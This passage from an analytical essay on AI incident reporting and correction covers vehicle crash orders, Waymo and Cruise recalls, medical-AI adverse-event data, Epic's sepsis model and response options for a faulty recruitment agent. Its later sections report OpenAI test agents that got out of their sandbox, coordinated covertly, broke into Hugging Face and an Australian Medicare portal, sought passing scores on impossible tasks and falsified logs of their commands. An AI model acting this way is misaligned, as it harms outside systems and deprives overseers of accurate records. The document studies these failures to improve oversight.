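This works if the company can explain what went wrong. Reed and colleagues argue that companies often can't, because an AI agent's actions are hard to predict or reproduce, and the agent's own explanation may have nothing to do with how it reached its decision. A regulator can therefore learn little from one breach about whether the same product, or a similar one, will cause another. They want reviewers to have real-time access to logs, test results and documentation, with clear escalation routes and possibly the authority to suspend a system. People couldn't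 read all this material, so AI would have to do most of the supervising.

They also see an advantage that reports from individual firms can't offer. When many companies depend on the same models, cloud services and data, one change can affect them all before any single company notices. They quote the Mills Review, a 2026 review for the FCA, which makes this point about finance and recommends an AI-based supervisory model. The point applies equally to 400 employers that share an extraction tool.

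The argument is strongest for agents that act quickly and differently each time. It is weaker for the diploma fault, which the provider can reproduce by running the same CV through version 1.8 again. An ordinary investigation after the event would find the cause, but somebody has to start one, so in this case a regulator needs an early sign of trouble more than a live view of every action.

Cost is the most obvious objection. Companies would have to convert their logs to a common format, and authorities would have to store, protect and analyse them. The burden would be heaviest for smaller providers, but even a large provider might struggle if several countries demanded live access in different formats, which could easily happen with rules on online content. Reed and colleagues recognise that national rules could overlap and contradict each other, and they call for coordination, which will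 take time.

Privacy may be a more serious objection. Real-time access to the recruitment agent's logs would give the state a continuous view of the job applications of people who had never complained. Some would be applying for work in politics, journalism or the authority itself. A later government might also want to use the data for another purpose.

Regulators also lack staff. The AI Office has about 125 employees, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, and Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, considers this far too few for the risks. Legal powers don't guarantee access. It took months for the EU to test Anthropic's Mythos model, following American export control orders.

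Reed and colleagues suggest that only staff at the large AI providers may have the necessary expertise, so the law might require those companies to do the analysis. This would save public money, but it would also put the companies under supervision back in charge of interpreting the data. Microsoft funded the project behind the paper. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but an authority should be cautious about handing over the analysis.

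Supervisory software can also be too strict. According to the National Law Review's summary, the Mills Review warns that the FCA must set its tolerances and thresholds so that closer monitoring doesn't discourage innovation, competition or reasonable risk-taking. If the regulator wrote to small employers every time it saw a morning of unusual activity, employers might switch to tools with less monitoring, or none.

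For the recruitment agent, a small feed would probably be enough. Each day the provider could send the authority one table of rejection rates by country of training and software version, pooled across all employers. If the table left out names and CVs and the groups were large enough, it would reveal very little about anyone. The diploma fault would stand out on the first day, with about 200 rejections of foreign-trained applicants instead of the usual 100.

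Such a table would show only the harms that somebody had thought to include, and the provider could calculate it wrongly or dishonestly. The authority would therefore still need its power to demand traces, and it could check the figures with its invented nurses. If a sudden gap appeared in the table, the authority would know which version to ask about while the provider still had the logs.

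## What reporting on automated vehicles and medical AI has achieved

Unlike recruitment software, automated vehicles and medical devices already have a reporting record to judge. American companies have had to report crashes of automated vehicles since 2021, and makers of medical devices, including devices that use AI, report injuries and malfunctions to the FDA. The vehicle system alone has produced thousands of reports. It is harder to find out how often a report led to a fix.

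### The American order on vehicle crashes

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for vehicle safety, collects crash reports under a standing order. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and applies only to the companies it names, which numbered 106 in May 2026.

The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving under at least some conditions, and Level 2 driver assistance, which can steer and brake but needs a person to pay attention the whole time. A crash is reportable only if the system was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it.

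| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 assistance |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a person taken to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | 5 days | No report |
| Other damage above $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Smaller damage, if the automated vehicle hit something or no other vehicle was involved | 15th of the next month | No report |
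| No impact | No report | No report |

These triggers leave little room for interpretation. A company has "notice" of a crash as soon as it receives an allegation from any source, even an unverified one. If the EU's 15-day limit for serious incidents worked this way, the recruitment provider's 15 days would probably have started on day 2, when the hospital passed on the nurse's complaint. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

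NHTSA publishes the reports every month. Companies can claim confidentiality for only three fields: the software version, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of what happened. These fields are among the most useful for working out the cause.

The 2025 amendment made reporting easier for companies. It extended the one-day deadline for reporting the most serious crashes. In *Supporting Statements Part A*, NHTSA's justification for the new rules, Roach (2026) explains that the agency often didn't follow up for several days anyway, and that most companies contacted it directly about notable crashes. NHTSA also stopped requiring many duplicate reports and reports of some minor crashes, and cut its estimate of the companies' annual workload from 31,319 hours to 19,208. Companies no longer have to confirm each month that they have nothing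 to report, so outsiders can't tell whether a company that files nothing had no crashes or forgot to report them.

The agency expects 9,574 reports and updates a year. It estimates that three-quarters of reports take about 15 minutes each to review, which would total roughly 1,800 hours a year, or about one full-time analyst. The remaining quarter take longer, and investigations require additional time.

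When NHTSA consulted on extending the order, several commenters asked for a broader system. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA declined to collect data on near misses because of the burden on companies. It also rejected independent verification, including a proposal for cryptographic ledgers similar to the hash chains described earlier, partly because verification would delay the reports. The agency calls the order an early-warning mechanism and says it can ask for more detail whenever it investigates. It plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

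### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's robotaxis sometimes stopped for a bus and then drove on too early.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that an older feature, meant to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, caused a fault only after a software release dated 20 August. The release changed how the software predicted what others would do, and in some cars it then calculated that the car was in the bus's way and should move.

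| Date | Event | Days since the first known case |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | Waymo's monitoring records a car that slows to 5 mph for a bus, then drives on | 0 |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation | 25 |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee decides to send out an urgent software fix | 38 |
| 17 November | All affected vehicles have the fix | 56 |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles | 79 |
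| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the recall worked | 410 |

The crash order played no visible part in this apparent success for reporting. Waymo had nothing to report under the order because passing a bus without hitting anyone isn't a crash. According to Michigan Public (2025), an Atlanta television station had aired video of a Waymo car driving around a school bus in September. NHTSA's opening file, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), cites media reports as the prompt and lists one incident from the media and none from the manufacturer. NHTSA reasoned that a fleet driving about two million miles a week had probably done this before.

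Waymo's own telemetry helped its engineers find the cause in October, while they were studying a rise in such events. It is unclear from the recall report whether this was before or after the investigation opened. The engineers might have repaired the fault just as quickly without NHTSA, or the video and the investigation may have led them to give it higher priority.

The school district in Austin, Texas, supplied more outside evidence. Its buses have cameras that film passing vehicles, and by 20 November it had documented 19 violations. The Washington Times reports the district's claim that five happened after Waymo said it had updated the software. Some of the cars involved may not have had the fix yet, because Waymo installed it in stages over twelve days. Four days after the district's letter, an NHTSA official emailed Waymo to ask whether it would stop driving at pick-up and drop-off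 times, as the district had requested (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

Waymo owns its whole fleet, so it updated every car without needing individual owners to visit a garage. The recruitment provider can also update the agent everywhere it is used if it hosts the agent itself.

### Fixes that didn't hold

On 12 January 2026, eight weeks after the update, another Waymo car encountered a school bus in Austin and at first stopped correctly. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigator, the car then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

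The software fix couldn't have prevented this, because the person who answered the car's request for help made the mistake. Someone who checked only whether every vehicle had the new software would have found nothing wrong.

NHTSA's query of November 2026 covers 2,895 vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the known violations happened after the fix was complete. This doesn't show that the fix had no effect. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete, whereas almost a year passed between the fix and the query. Roughly four-fifths of the school days in the whole period came after the fix, so most violations would have happened after it even if it had halved the rate.

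Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. This is weak evidence too, because schools were closed for part of that time and a car can be cited only if someone saw it. A better test would be whether the update reduced the share of encounters with stopped buses in which the car drove on too early. Waymo's logs should contain the data needed to calculate this.

A second Waymo problem followed a similar course. In April and May 2026, Waymo cars drove onto closed ramps and into construction zones in Arizona and California. The company paused freeway rides in four markets and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, 2026). Freeway rides resumed in July (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, 2026). On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure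 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the ban will last until the company shows the DMV that its corrections work. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets. Here a state applied the rule that many parties may restrict a system's operation but only one may lift the restrictions. In July, by contrast, Waymo apparently ended its own pause once it was satisfied with the repair.

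A company can also admit that a repair is unfinished. When Waymo recalled its vehicles in May 2026 because they might not stop for flooded lanes, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) recorded that all of them had received an "interim remedy". A regulator reading this at least knows to check the repair again later.

Crash reports have contributed to other recalls. In May 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo that covered 22 incidents, including collisions with gates and chains. Some of the incidents had been reported under the order. A year later, Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles whose software it had already updated. The order may work reasonably well for faults that cause collisions.

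### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked hard but ran over her before stopping. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

The car's data and video showed this second movement, and Cruise's staff quickly found it. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. At those meetings, Cruise's staff tried to play the full video but had connection problems, and none of them mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left it out. The law firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude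 towards regulators.

California's DMV said it learned of the second movement from another government agency and did not receive the full video until 13 October. Cruise disputed this and said it had shown the full video at the first meeting. On 24 October, the DMV suspended the company's driverless permits. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later, and in November it recalled 950 vehicles to change how they respond after a collision. Its chief executive resigned the same month.

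The penalties came much later. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for the incomplete reports. That November, it admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December.

The reporting duty didn't make Cruise disclose everything, but it made omitting an embarrassing detail an offence that the authorities could punish. The permits mattered more in the short term, because the state could take the cars off the road within weeks, while the federal penalty took almost a year.

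Cruise's omission also points to a weakness in reports that rely on a written account. A company can leave out an event and still write only true sentences. A question such as "Did the vehicle move again after the impact?" would have required a clear answer. For the recruitment agent, a form could include a question about how many other applicants the same software version had processed. Without it, the provider might describe the nurse's case accurately and never mention the others.

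### Why crash counts can't rank companies

Journalists and investors can't use NHTSA's crash reports alone to find the safest company, because the order that requires the reports doesn't collect the miles each fleet drives. NHTSA says the order isn't designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. Suppose one company has 60 crashes in 30 million miles and another has 20 in 4 million. The first has three times as many crashes but a lower crash rate, at 2 per million miles compared with 5.

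Dividing by miles would still leave several problems:

- Reporting rules differ. A robotaxi that scrapes a parked car produces a report, but a car with Level 2 assistance that does the same usually doesn't.
- Companies don't learn of the same share of crashes. A robotaxi operator has sensors and recordings from every vehicle, while a manufacturer of private cars may depend on customers to complain. The company that monitors its cars best can therefore look the most dangerous.
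- Driving conditions differ. A million miles on a quiet freeway isn't comparable to a million in central San Francisco.
- The rules changed in 2025. Companies previously had to report every crash of an automated driving system, so a lower count after June 2025 may only reflect the new threshold.
- Some older records are wrong. On its data page, NHTSA says that companies had classified some automated driving systems as Level 2, and vice versa.

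Miles can also be the wrong measure. Waymo received 12 citations linked to the school-bus fault in about seven weeks, or roughly one per 1.2 million miles at two million miles a week. But a car meets a stopped school bus on very few of those miles, so the risk per encounter could be much higher. Similarly, the recruitment agent's diploma fault affects only one action in 1,000, but if only 200 applicants a day had foreign nursing diplomas, the same 100 errors would affect half of them.

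### The UN regulation on automated driving

Other countries may soon use a different model. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, has been preparing global rules for automated driving systems. Its working party on automated vehicles approved a draft in January 2026, and the forum scheduled a vote for June. Once adopted, such rules normally take at least six months to come into force, and national governments then have to apply them. Even on the fastest timetable, the rules couldn't have produced any evidence by November 2026.

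The draft would require manufacturers to have a safety management system, present a documented case that the vehicle is safe, and monitor it in use. They would have to report serious safety events promptly and send periodic summaries. The draft also treats more events as safety-relevant than NHTSA's order, which is limited to crashes. It might therefore cover some cases like the school buses, but a regulator would still depend on the manufacturer to notice them.

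### Adverse-event reports on medical AI

In the United States, a manufacturer must normally tell the FDA within 30 days if its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could cause one if it happened again. The FDA publishes these reports in its MAUDE database. The system covers AI-enabled devices such as software that marks suspicious areas on a scan, but the agency designed it for products like pumps and implants.

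Three studies have looked at what it contains on AI:

| Study | Sample | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* | 943 reports on about 820 devices cleared from 2010 to 2023 | A handful of products account for nearly all reports |
| Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* | 429 reports | 108 possibly involved the AI; 148 gave too little information to tell |
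| Lyell, Wang and colleagues (2023), *More than algorithms* | 266 safety events from 2015 to 2021 | Problems with the data going into the device contributed to 82% |

The concentration of reports that Babic and colleagues found makes it hard to learn anything about the other devices. Most of those devices had no reports, which could mean that they were safe, that few hospitals used them, or that nobody recognised their mistakes. The database has the same problem as the crash counts, because it doesn't record how often doctors use each device. Babic and colleagues also found that many records lacked information, and point out that the reporting categories don't fit faults such as a gradual decline in accuracy when a hospital's patients change.

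Handley and colleagues found that in over a third of the reports they studied, a reader couldn't tell whether the AI had played any part. A report saying only that a scan "gave a wrong result" might describe a bad model, a dirty lens or a technician's mistake. The software version, the input and the output would often be enough to identify the cause, which is why the sample log for the nurse's rejection includes all three.

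Lyell and colleagues' results are the most relevant to the nurse's case. In most of the cases they studied, something went wrong before the algorithm ran, for example because an image was poor or incomplete. The agent's scoring model likewise worked as intended but was given the wrong qualifications. They also found that problems with how people used a device made up only 7% of the events but were about four times as likely to involve harm as problems with the device itself. These figures cover only reported events, and people may be more likely to report a mistake in use when someone gets hurt.

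The FDA seems to recognise that incident reports aren't enough. In January 2025 it published draft guidance that encourages manufacturers to plan how they will monitor an AI device's performance after sale. On 30 September 2025 it asked the public how to measure performance in real use, including which data to collect, how to detect decline and what should trigger a response. The comment period closed on 1 December. Neither document required manufacturers to send performance data.

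### Epic's sepsis model

A study of one hospital software product shows what can be learned from performance data. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, offered hospitals software that estimated each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used it, although it hadn't gone through FDA clearance.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of a sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre. The researchers compared the model's scores with what later happened to each patient, including those for whom it had raised no alarm.

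| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of sepsis cases, and only about one alert in eight was correct. Its overall accuracy score was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Epic's documentation reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83. Epic disputed the findings, and results from one medical centre may not apply elsewhere. A different alert threshold would have changed the numbers in the table, but not the 0.63 score.

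Incident reports probably would not have revealed this. When the model missed a patient, doctors often noticed the sepsis themselves, and if they didn't, any death that followed looked like an ordinary death from sepsis. The misses caused no frozen screens or error messages. A doctor who ignored a false alert would have had no reason to report it. Any one of the 1,709 misses could have been attributed to bad luck, and the pattern was visible only in the complete table.

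Epic released a revised version in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. No regulator had ordered the change, and the criticism probably contributed to it, though Epic could have been planning an update anyway.

The recruitment provider could do the same with the random 2% of applications that recruiters assess without the match score. If it looked only at complaints, it would miss errors that nobody reported, like a hospital that learns about missed sepsis only from the families of patients who died.

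### What came before a correction

The four main cases have some things in common:

| Case | Evidence from outside the company | Pressure | Correction | Check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, school buses | Television video, cameras on buses | Federal investigation | Software update and recall of 3,067 vehicles | Federal query a year later |
| Waymo, construction zones | Passengers and police | Company's own pause, then a state ban | Recall of nearly 3,900 vehicles, which didn't fully work | State must approve a return to freeways |
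| Cruise | Another agency's knowledge of the full events | Loss of state permits | Recall of 950 vehicles | Little chance to check, as the business closed |
| Epic | Patients' outcomes at one medical centre | Published criticism | Revised model | Largely left to hospitals |

In each case, someone outside the company had evidence that the company didn't control, and official reports were useful mainly when combined with that evidence. A regulator could compare Cruise's account with the full video, or Waymo's claim of a completed fix with the dates on Austin's recordings. A rejected applicant rarely has comparable evidence. The nurse has her diploma and an email, so the rest of the evidence would have to come from the log.

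The companies also risked losing business, because California could take robotaxis off its roads and Epic's customers could switch off a model they no longer trusted. NHTSA's early-warning system would probably achieve less if the agency couldn't investigate or seek a recall. The FDA also has powers to act on the reports in its database, but they are hard to use when a third of those reports don't show whether the AI was involved.

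These four cases can't show how often reporting leads to correction. They became well known because something went visibly wrong, while a crash report that led an engineer to repair a minor fault the next day would have left little public trace. The cases also have no comparison groups. A fair test would follow a large random sample of reports and record whether each led to a change and whether the same failure came back.

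## Acting on warnings and finding where oversight breaks down

The corrections in those cases ranged from a software update to a ban on freeway driving. Anyone who confirms a warning about the recruitment agent has a similar range of options. The mildest response that stops the harm is usually best, because stronger measures take longer to reverse and also affect employers and applicants whom the fault did not harm.

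### Five responses, from closer review to recall

| Response | Who can order it | Time to take effect | Unfinished tasks | Evidence before restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer review: people check more of the agent's work | The employer, provider or outside evaluator | Hours, if reviewers are free | Continue as normal | Reviewers find an innocent explanation, or no errors in a large enough sample |
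| Fewer permissions: the agent may no longer send certain rejections | An employer for its own copy; the provider, evaluator or an automatic rule for all | Seconds to minutes | The agent finishes scoring, then holds the email for a recruiter | Reviewers know the cause, and the repair passes a test on new cases |
| Earlier version: the provider reinstalls version 1.7 of the extraction tool | The provider, perhaps at the evaluator's request | Hours, if it kept the old version | Start again from the original CV | The next version passes the same test |
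| Suspension: the agent stops entirely | An employer for its own copy, the provider for all, or a public authority | Minutes for a company, days or longer for an authority | Recruiters take over, and employers extend closing dates | The same test, independent approval and a gradual return |
| Recall: every employer disables the product | The provider or a public authority | Days to months | Recruiters take over for good, or until a new product arrives | A repaired product that has gone through the legal checks again |

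Closer review is the right response to a warning that may have an innocent explanation. In the example from early 2028, the provider's analyst noticed the gap for foreign-trained applicants on day 20, but nobody knew why it existed. The provider didn't confirm the fault until day 24, and the agent wrongly rejected about 400 more people in those four days. Opening twenty traces takes 100 minutes, so the provider had no good reason to take that long. If it expected to need four days, it should have held the doubtful rejections while it looked.

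Taking away a permission can interrupt tasks. The agent sends 20,000 rejections a day and takes about nine seconds over each, so on average about two are in progress at once (20,000 × 9 / 86,400). Stopping even one halfway can do harm. If the agent has marked the nurse as rejected in the hospital's database but not yet emailed her, she won't get an answer, and recruiters won't see her among the open applications. The provider should define safe stopping points in advance and keep a list of every task it interrupts. These precautions matter more for agents that work for hours, which could leave a customer charged for an order that nobody ships.

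Going back to version 1.7 would end the diploma fault within hours if the update to version 1.8 caused it. It would also bring back any faults that version 1.8 fixed, including security holes. The rest of the agent may have changed too. If the language model's developer has replaced the model since the update, nobody has run version 1.7 with the new one, so the provider should test the combination before switching 400 employers to it.

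Suspension makes sense when nobody knows how far a fault extends, or when the agent has acted outside its permissions. It would be excessive for a fault as narrow as the misread diplomas. A recall goes further than suspension. Under the AI Act, disabling a system that customers already have counts as a recall, even if nothing is returned to the provider. An authority might order one if the provider can't or won't repair the system.

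None of these responses helps people whom the agent has already rejected. Suppose version 1.8 ran for 53 days and wrongly rejected 5,300 applicants. The tool found no required qualification in 600 applications a day, or 31,800 in total, and reading them all would take 2,650 hours. The provider could instead run them through version 1.7 and read only those where the two versions give different results. If version 1.7 reads the diplomas correctly, this leaves about 5,300 applications, which would take 442 hours to read. Many of the jobs will have been filled by then, but the hospital can still tell the nurse what happened and consider her for the next vacancy.

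Before restoring the agent's permissions everywhere, the provider could restore them at 20 employers for two weeks. If the fault were still there, there would be about five wrongful rejections a day across them, or 70 in total. Recruiters would find these by reading the roughly 30 applications a day in which the tool found no qualification, which would take two and a half hours a day. Finding no errors during the two weeks would be much better evidence than the provider's note that the repair is complete.

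### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and most of the activity came from an internal prototype it never meant to release. The case is therefore weak evidence about deployed agents, but much better evidence of how a company responds to its own alarms. OpenAI's technical report describes its response in unusual detail.

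| Date in 2026 | Stage | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Early sign | Agents reach the internet through a shared internal service; around this time, an internal team sees them leaving each other messages and going online without permission |
| 27 June | Detection | A security tool raises an alert; responders trace it to a hacking test, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | Detection | After an outage, responders discover that agents have administrator control of the service and take it offline |
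| 7 July | Restoration | The tests resume after repairs |
| 8 July | Occurrence | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 to 13 July | Occurrence | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's live systems |
| 16 July | Outside disclosure | Hugging Face announces a security incident |
| 19 July | Detection | Another alert points to unusual activity inside OpenAI |
| 20 July | Notification and response | OpenAI links its agents to the attack, informs Hugging Face and begins containment |
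| 21 July | Publication | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 23 to 29 July | Response | OpenAI shuts down the family of internal models, including a version it had overlooked |
| 29 July to 16 August | Outside review | METR examines the agents' behaviour |
| 26 August | Publication | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |

The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the attack. It reached people who could act, and they correctly worked out where the activity came from but decided that the test didn't need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a company that missed some warnings and failed to act on others. Better detection would help only with the missed warnings.

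The responders had found the agents' improvised message board in June, but OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about it, or understand its significance, when they dealt with the outage in early July. So they decided on repairs without knowing that the agents were sharing what they learned.

The restart on 7 July also came too early. OpenAI had blocked the weaknesses it knew about, and three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July. But within about a day of the restart, agents got online again by another route, which a test that repeated the earlier break-in would have missed. OpenAI needed evidence that agents couldn't get out at all. Testing for that is much harder and would have justified a longer pause.

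Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether its data was safe. Three days later, the two companies compared stolen credentials and other traces and realised they were probably investigating the same incident. Neither company could have made the connection from its own records alone.

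OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity after the most serious alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, the on-call staff would have had to stop the test on 27 June, because the alert was real. The rule only works for rare alerts, though. If the recruitment provider paused its agent for 30 minutes after each of its monitor's original 1,089 daily alerts, the agent would never run.

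OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but the estimate is the company's own, and in June its staff had two weeks' warning. The new rule about pausing is probably the more important change. In August, OpenAI was still developing software to stop a test automatically if nobody answered the page, and it had not yet specified who approves a restart.

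### METR's outside review

OpenAI invited METR to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days at OpenAI's offices, more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research did the work.

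They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Mistakes in the test had made many of the agents' tasks impossible, and those agents were looking for ways to get a passing score anyway. Agents divided up work and shared discoveries, so a reviewer who read only one transcript could have missed most of the activity.

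In roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents had falsified part of the record to show a different command from the one they had run. METR found only small-scale changes, but these are empirical evidence for keeping logs where agents can't reach them. Until now, the argument for doing so has mostly been from first principles.

The review had several limits. There was too much material for three people, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that METR calls often unreliable. OpenAI set the dates the review covered and could redact anything non-public beyond the basic terms of the engagement. METR reports that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it says otherwise. METR also used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

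METR also acknowledges that it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and that this affected some of its decisions during drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions, and I trust its factual findings, but an investigator with a legal right to be there wouldn't have to consider whether companies would invite outsiders again.

The visit was meant to last two days. OpenAI invited the researchers back twice, and on the last visit it gave them a more complete set of transcripts because they had pointed out gaps. An evaluator with a fixed two-day contract would have had to publish conclusions from the incomplete data.

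METR's report did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or planned repairs. OpenAI had other advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check key findings, but an oversight body can't use METR's report to judge whether the repairs address the cause. METR wants future investigations to cover this and, according to The Decoder, to examine whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

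### The Medicare portal

A few weeks before the Hugging Face attack, another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, and the agent had already failed to get non-public data from another agency. It opened public and non-public files on the Medicare website. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

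This agent was also internal and lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. But the portal was real and in public use, and its operator had no part in OpenAI's research. The dates below come mostly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event | Days since the breach |
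|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | Staff see the email during a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness, inform the Australian Signals Directorate and take the portal offline | 88 |
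| 17 September | Services Australia briefs its minister's advisers | 90 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute find out | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister announces the breach | 97 |
| 10 November | The government accepts 18 recommendations from a rapid review | 144 |

It was still 18 June in the United States when the breach happened, so some accounts use that date. Counting from 18 June to the email's Australian date gives 84 days, but the actual interval was 83.

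OpenAI didn't find the breach until it went back through records of billions of training and evaluation runs. It then took at least another 29 days to tell Australia. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he now thinks it is better to warn people with partial information. This seems right, because the portal was still online with the same weakness and anyone else could have used it in the meantime.

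Services Australia hadn't noticed the breach. In Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also look at why government systems had failed to detect it. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. The agency had logs, which its staff used in September to check OpenAI's account, but nobody had a reason to look at them before then.

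OpenAI sent its email to an address for public reports of security problems, where it sat for almost 36 hours. After a weekend, the agency confirmed the weakness and closed the portal fairly quickly. It classified the incident as low impact, which was a reasonable rating of the harm to its own data.

It was slower to involve anyone who might see a wider pattern. When an adviser asked on day 92 whether the AI Safety Institute knew, the agency's security chief said his team had concentrated on the cyber incident itself. The adviser suggested telling the institute soon, "as we will get asked when they were advised". A better reason was that the same company's agents might have visited other agencies. In September, the deputy prime minister described activity at three other government sites as entirely normal, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. By the October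 hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state sites.

The agency also had its own reasons to keep the breach quiet. On 18 September, its security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about it without mutual agreement. A few days of secrecy can help while staff repair a weakness. But a rule that relied on the affected organisation to inform the public would have failed as long as both sides preferred silence.

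The prime minister's department ran the rapid review with several other government bodies, including Services Australia, so it wasn't an outside review in the usual sense. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a blog post that cites the Guardian, notes that the government published the recommendations but not the findings. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the recommendations match what went wrong.

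One recommendation is that the Australian government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this creates no duty and sets no start date. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government also plans a dedicated regulator with significant penalties and may legislate in 2027.

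OpenAI will probably face no penalty for this breach. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law. It also reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, so they had not ruled one out. The government is considering an offence of failing to prevent such incidents, along with some protection for companies that report in time. That protection could be valuable because a company that finds an old breach in its own records, as OpenAI did, can otherwise avoid trouble by staying silent.

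### Testing whether the loop works

An auditor can test most of an oversight loop with five measures, without waiting for an incident this serious. The results below are invented. They describe the diploma fault, except for the last row, which covers all the provider's incidents in a year because a share of one incident wouldn't mean much.

| Measure | Where the auditor looks | Result |
|---|---|---|
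| Time between steps | Release notes, support tickets, decisions and repairs | 48 days from first ticket to repair |
| Warnings that led to a recorded decision | All tickets about the fault | 4 of 10 |
| Fixes that somebody confirmed afterwards | Every corrective action and its follow-up | 2 of 4 |
| Seeded events that reached the right person | Test cases that the auditor sent through the system | 12 of 20 |
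| Incidents first found by outsiders | The source of the first report | 5 of 8 |

**Time between steps.** The auditor should start with the release of version 1.8, even if the provider's account of the fault starts with the nurse's complaint 30 days later. If a ticket reached the provider about every five days, as in the earlier example, the first arrived on day 5 and the nurse's complaint was roughly the sixth. The provider repaired the tool on day 53.

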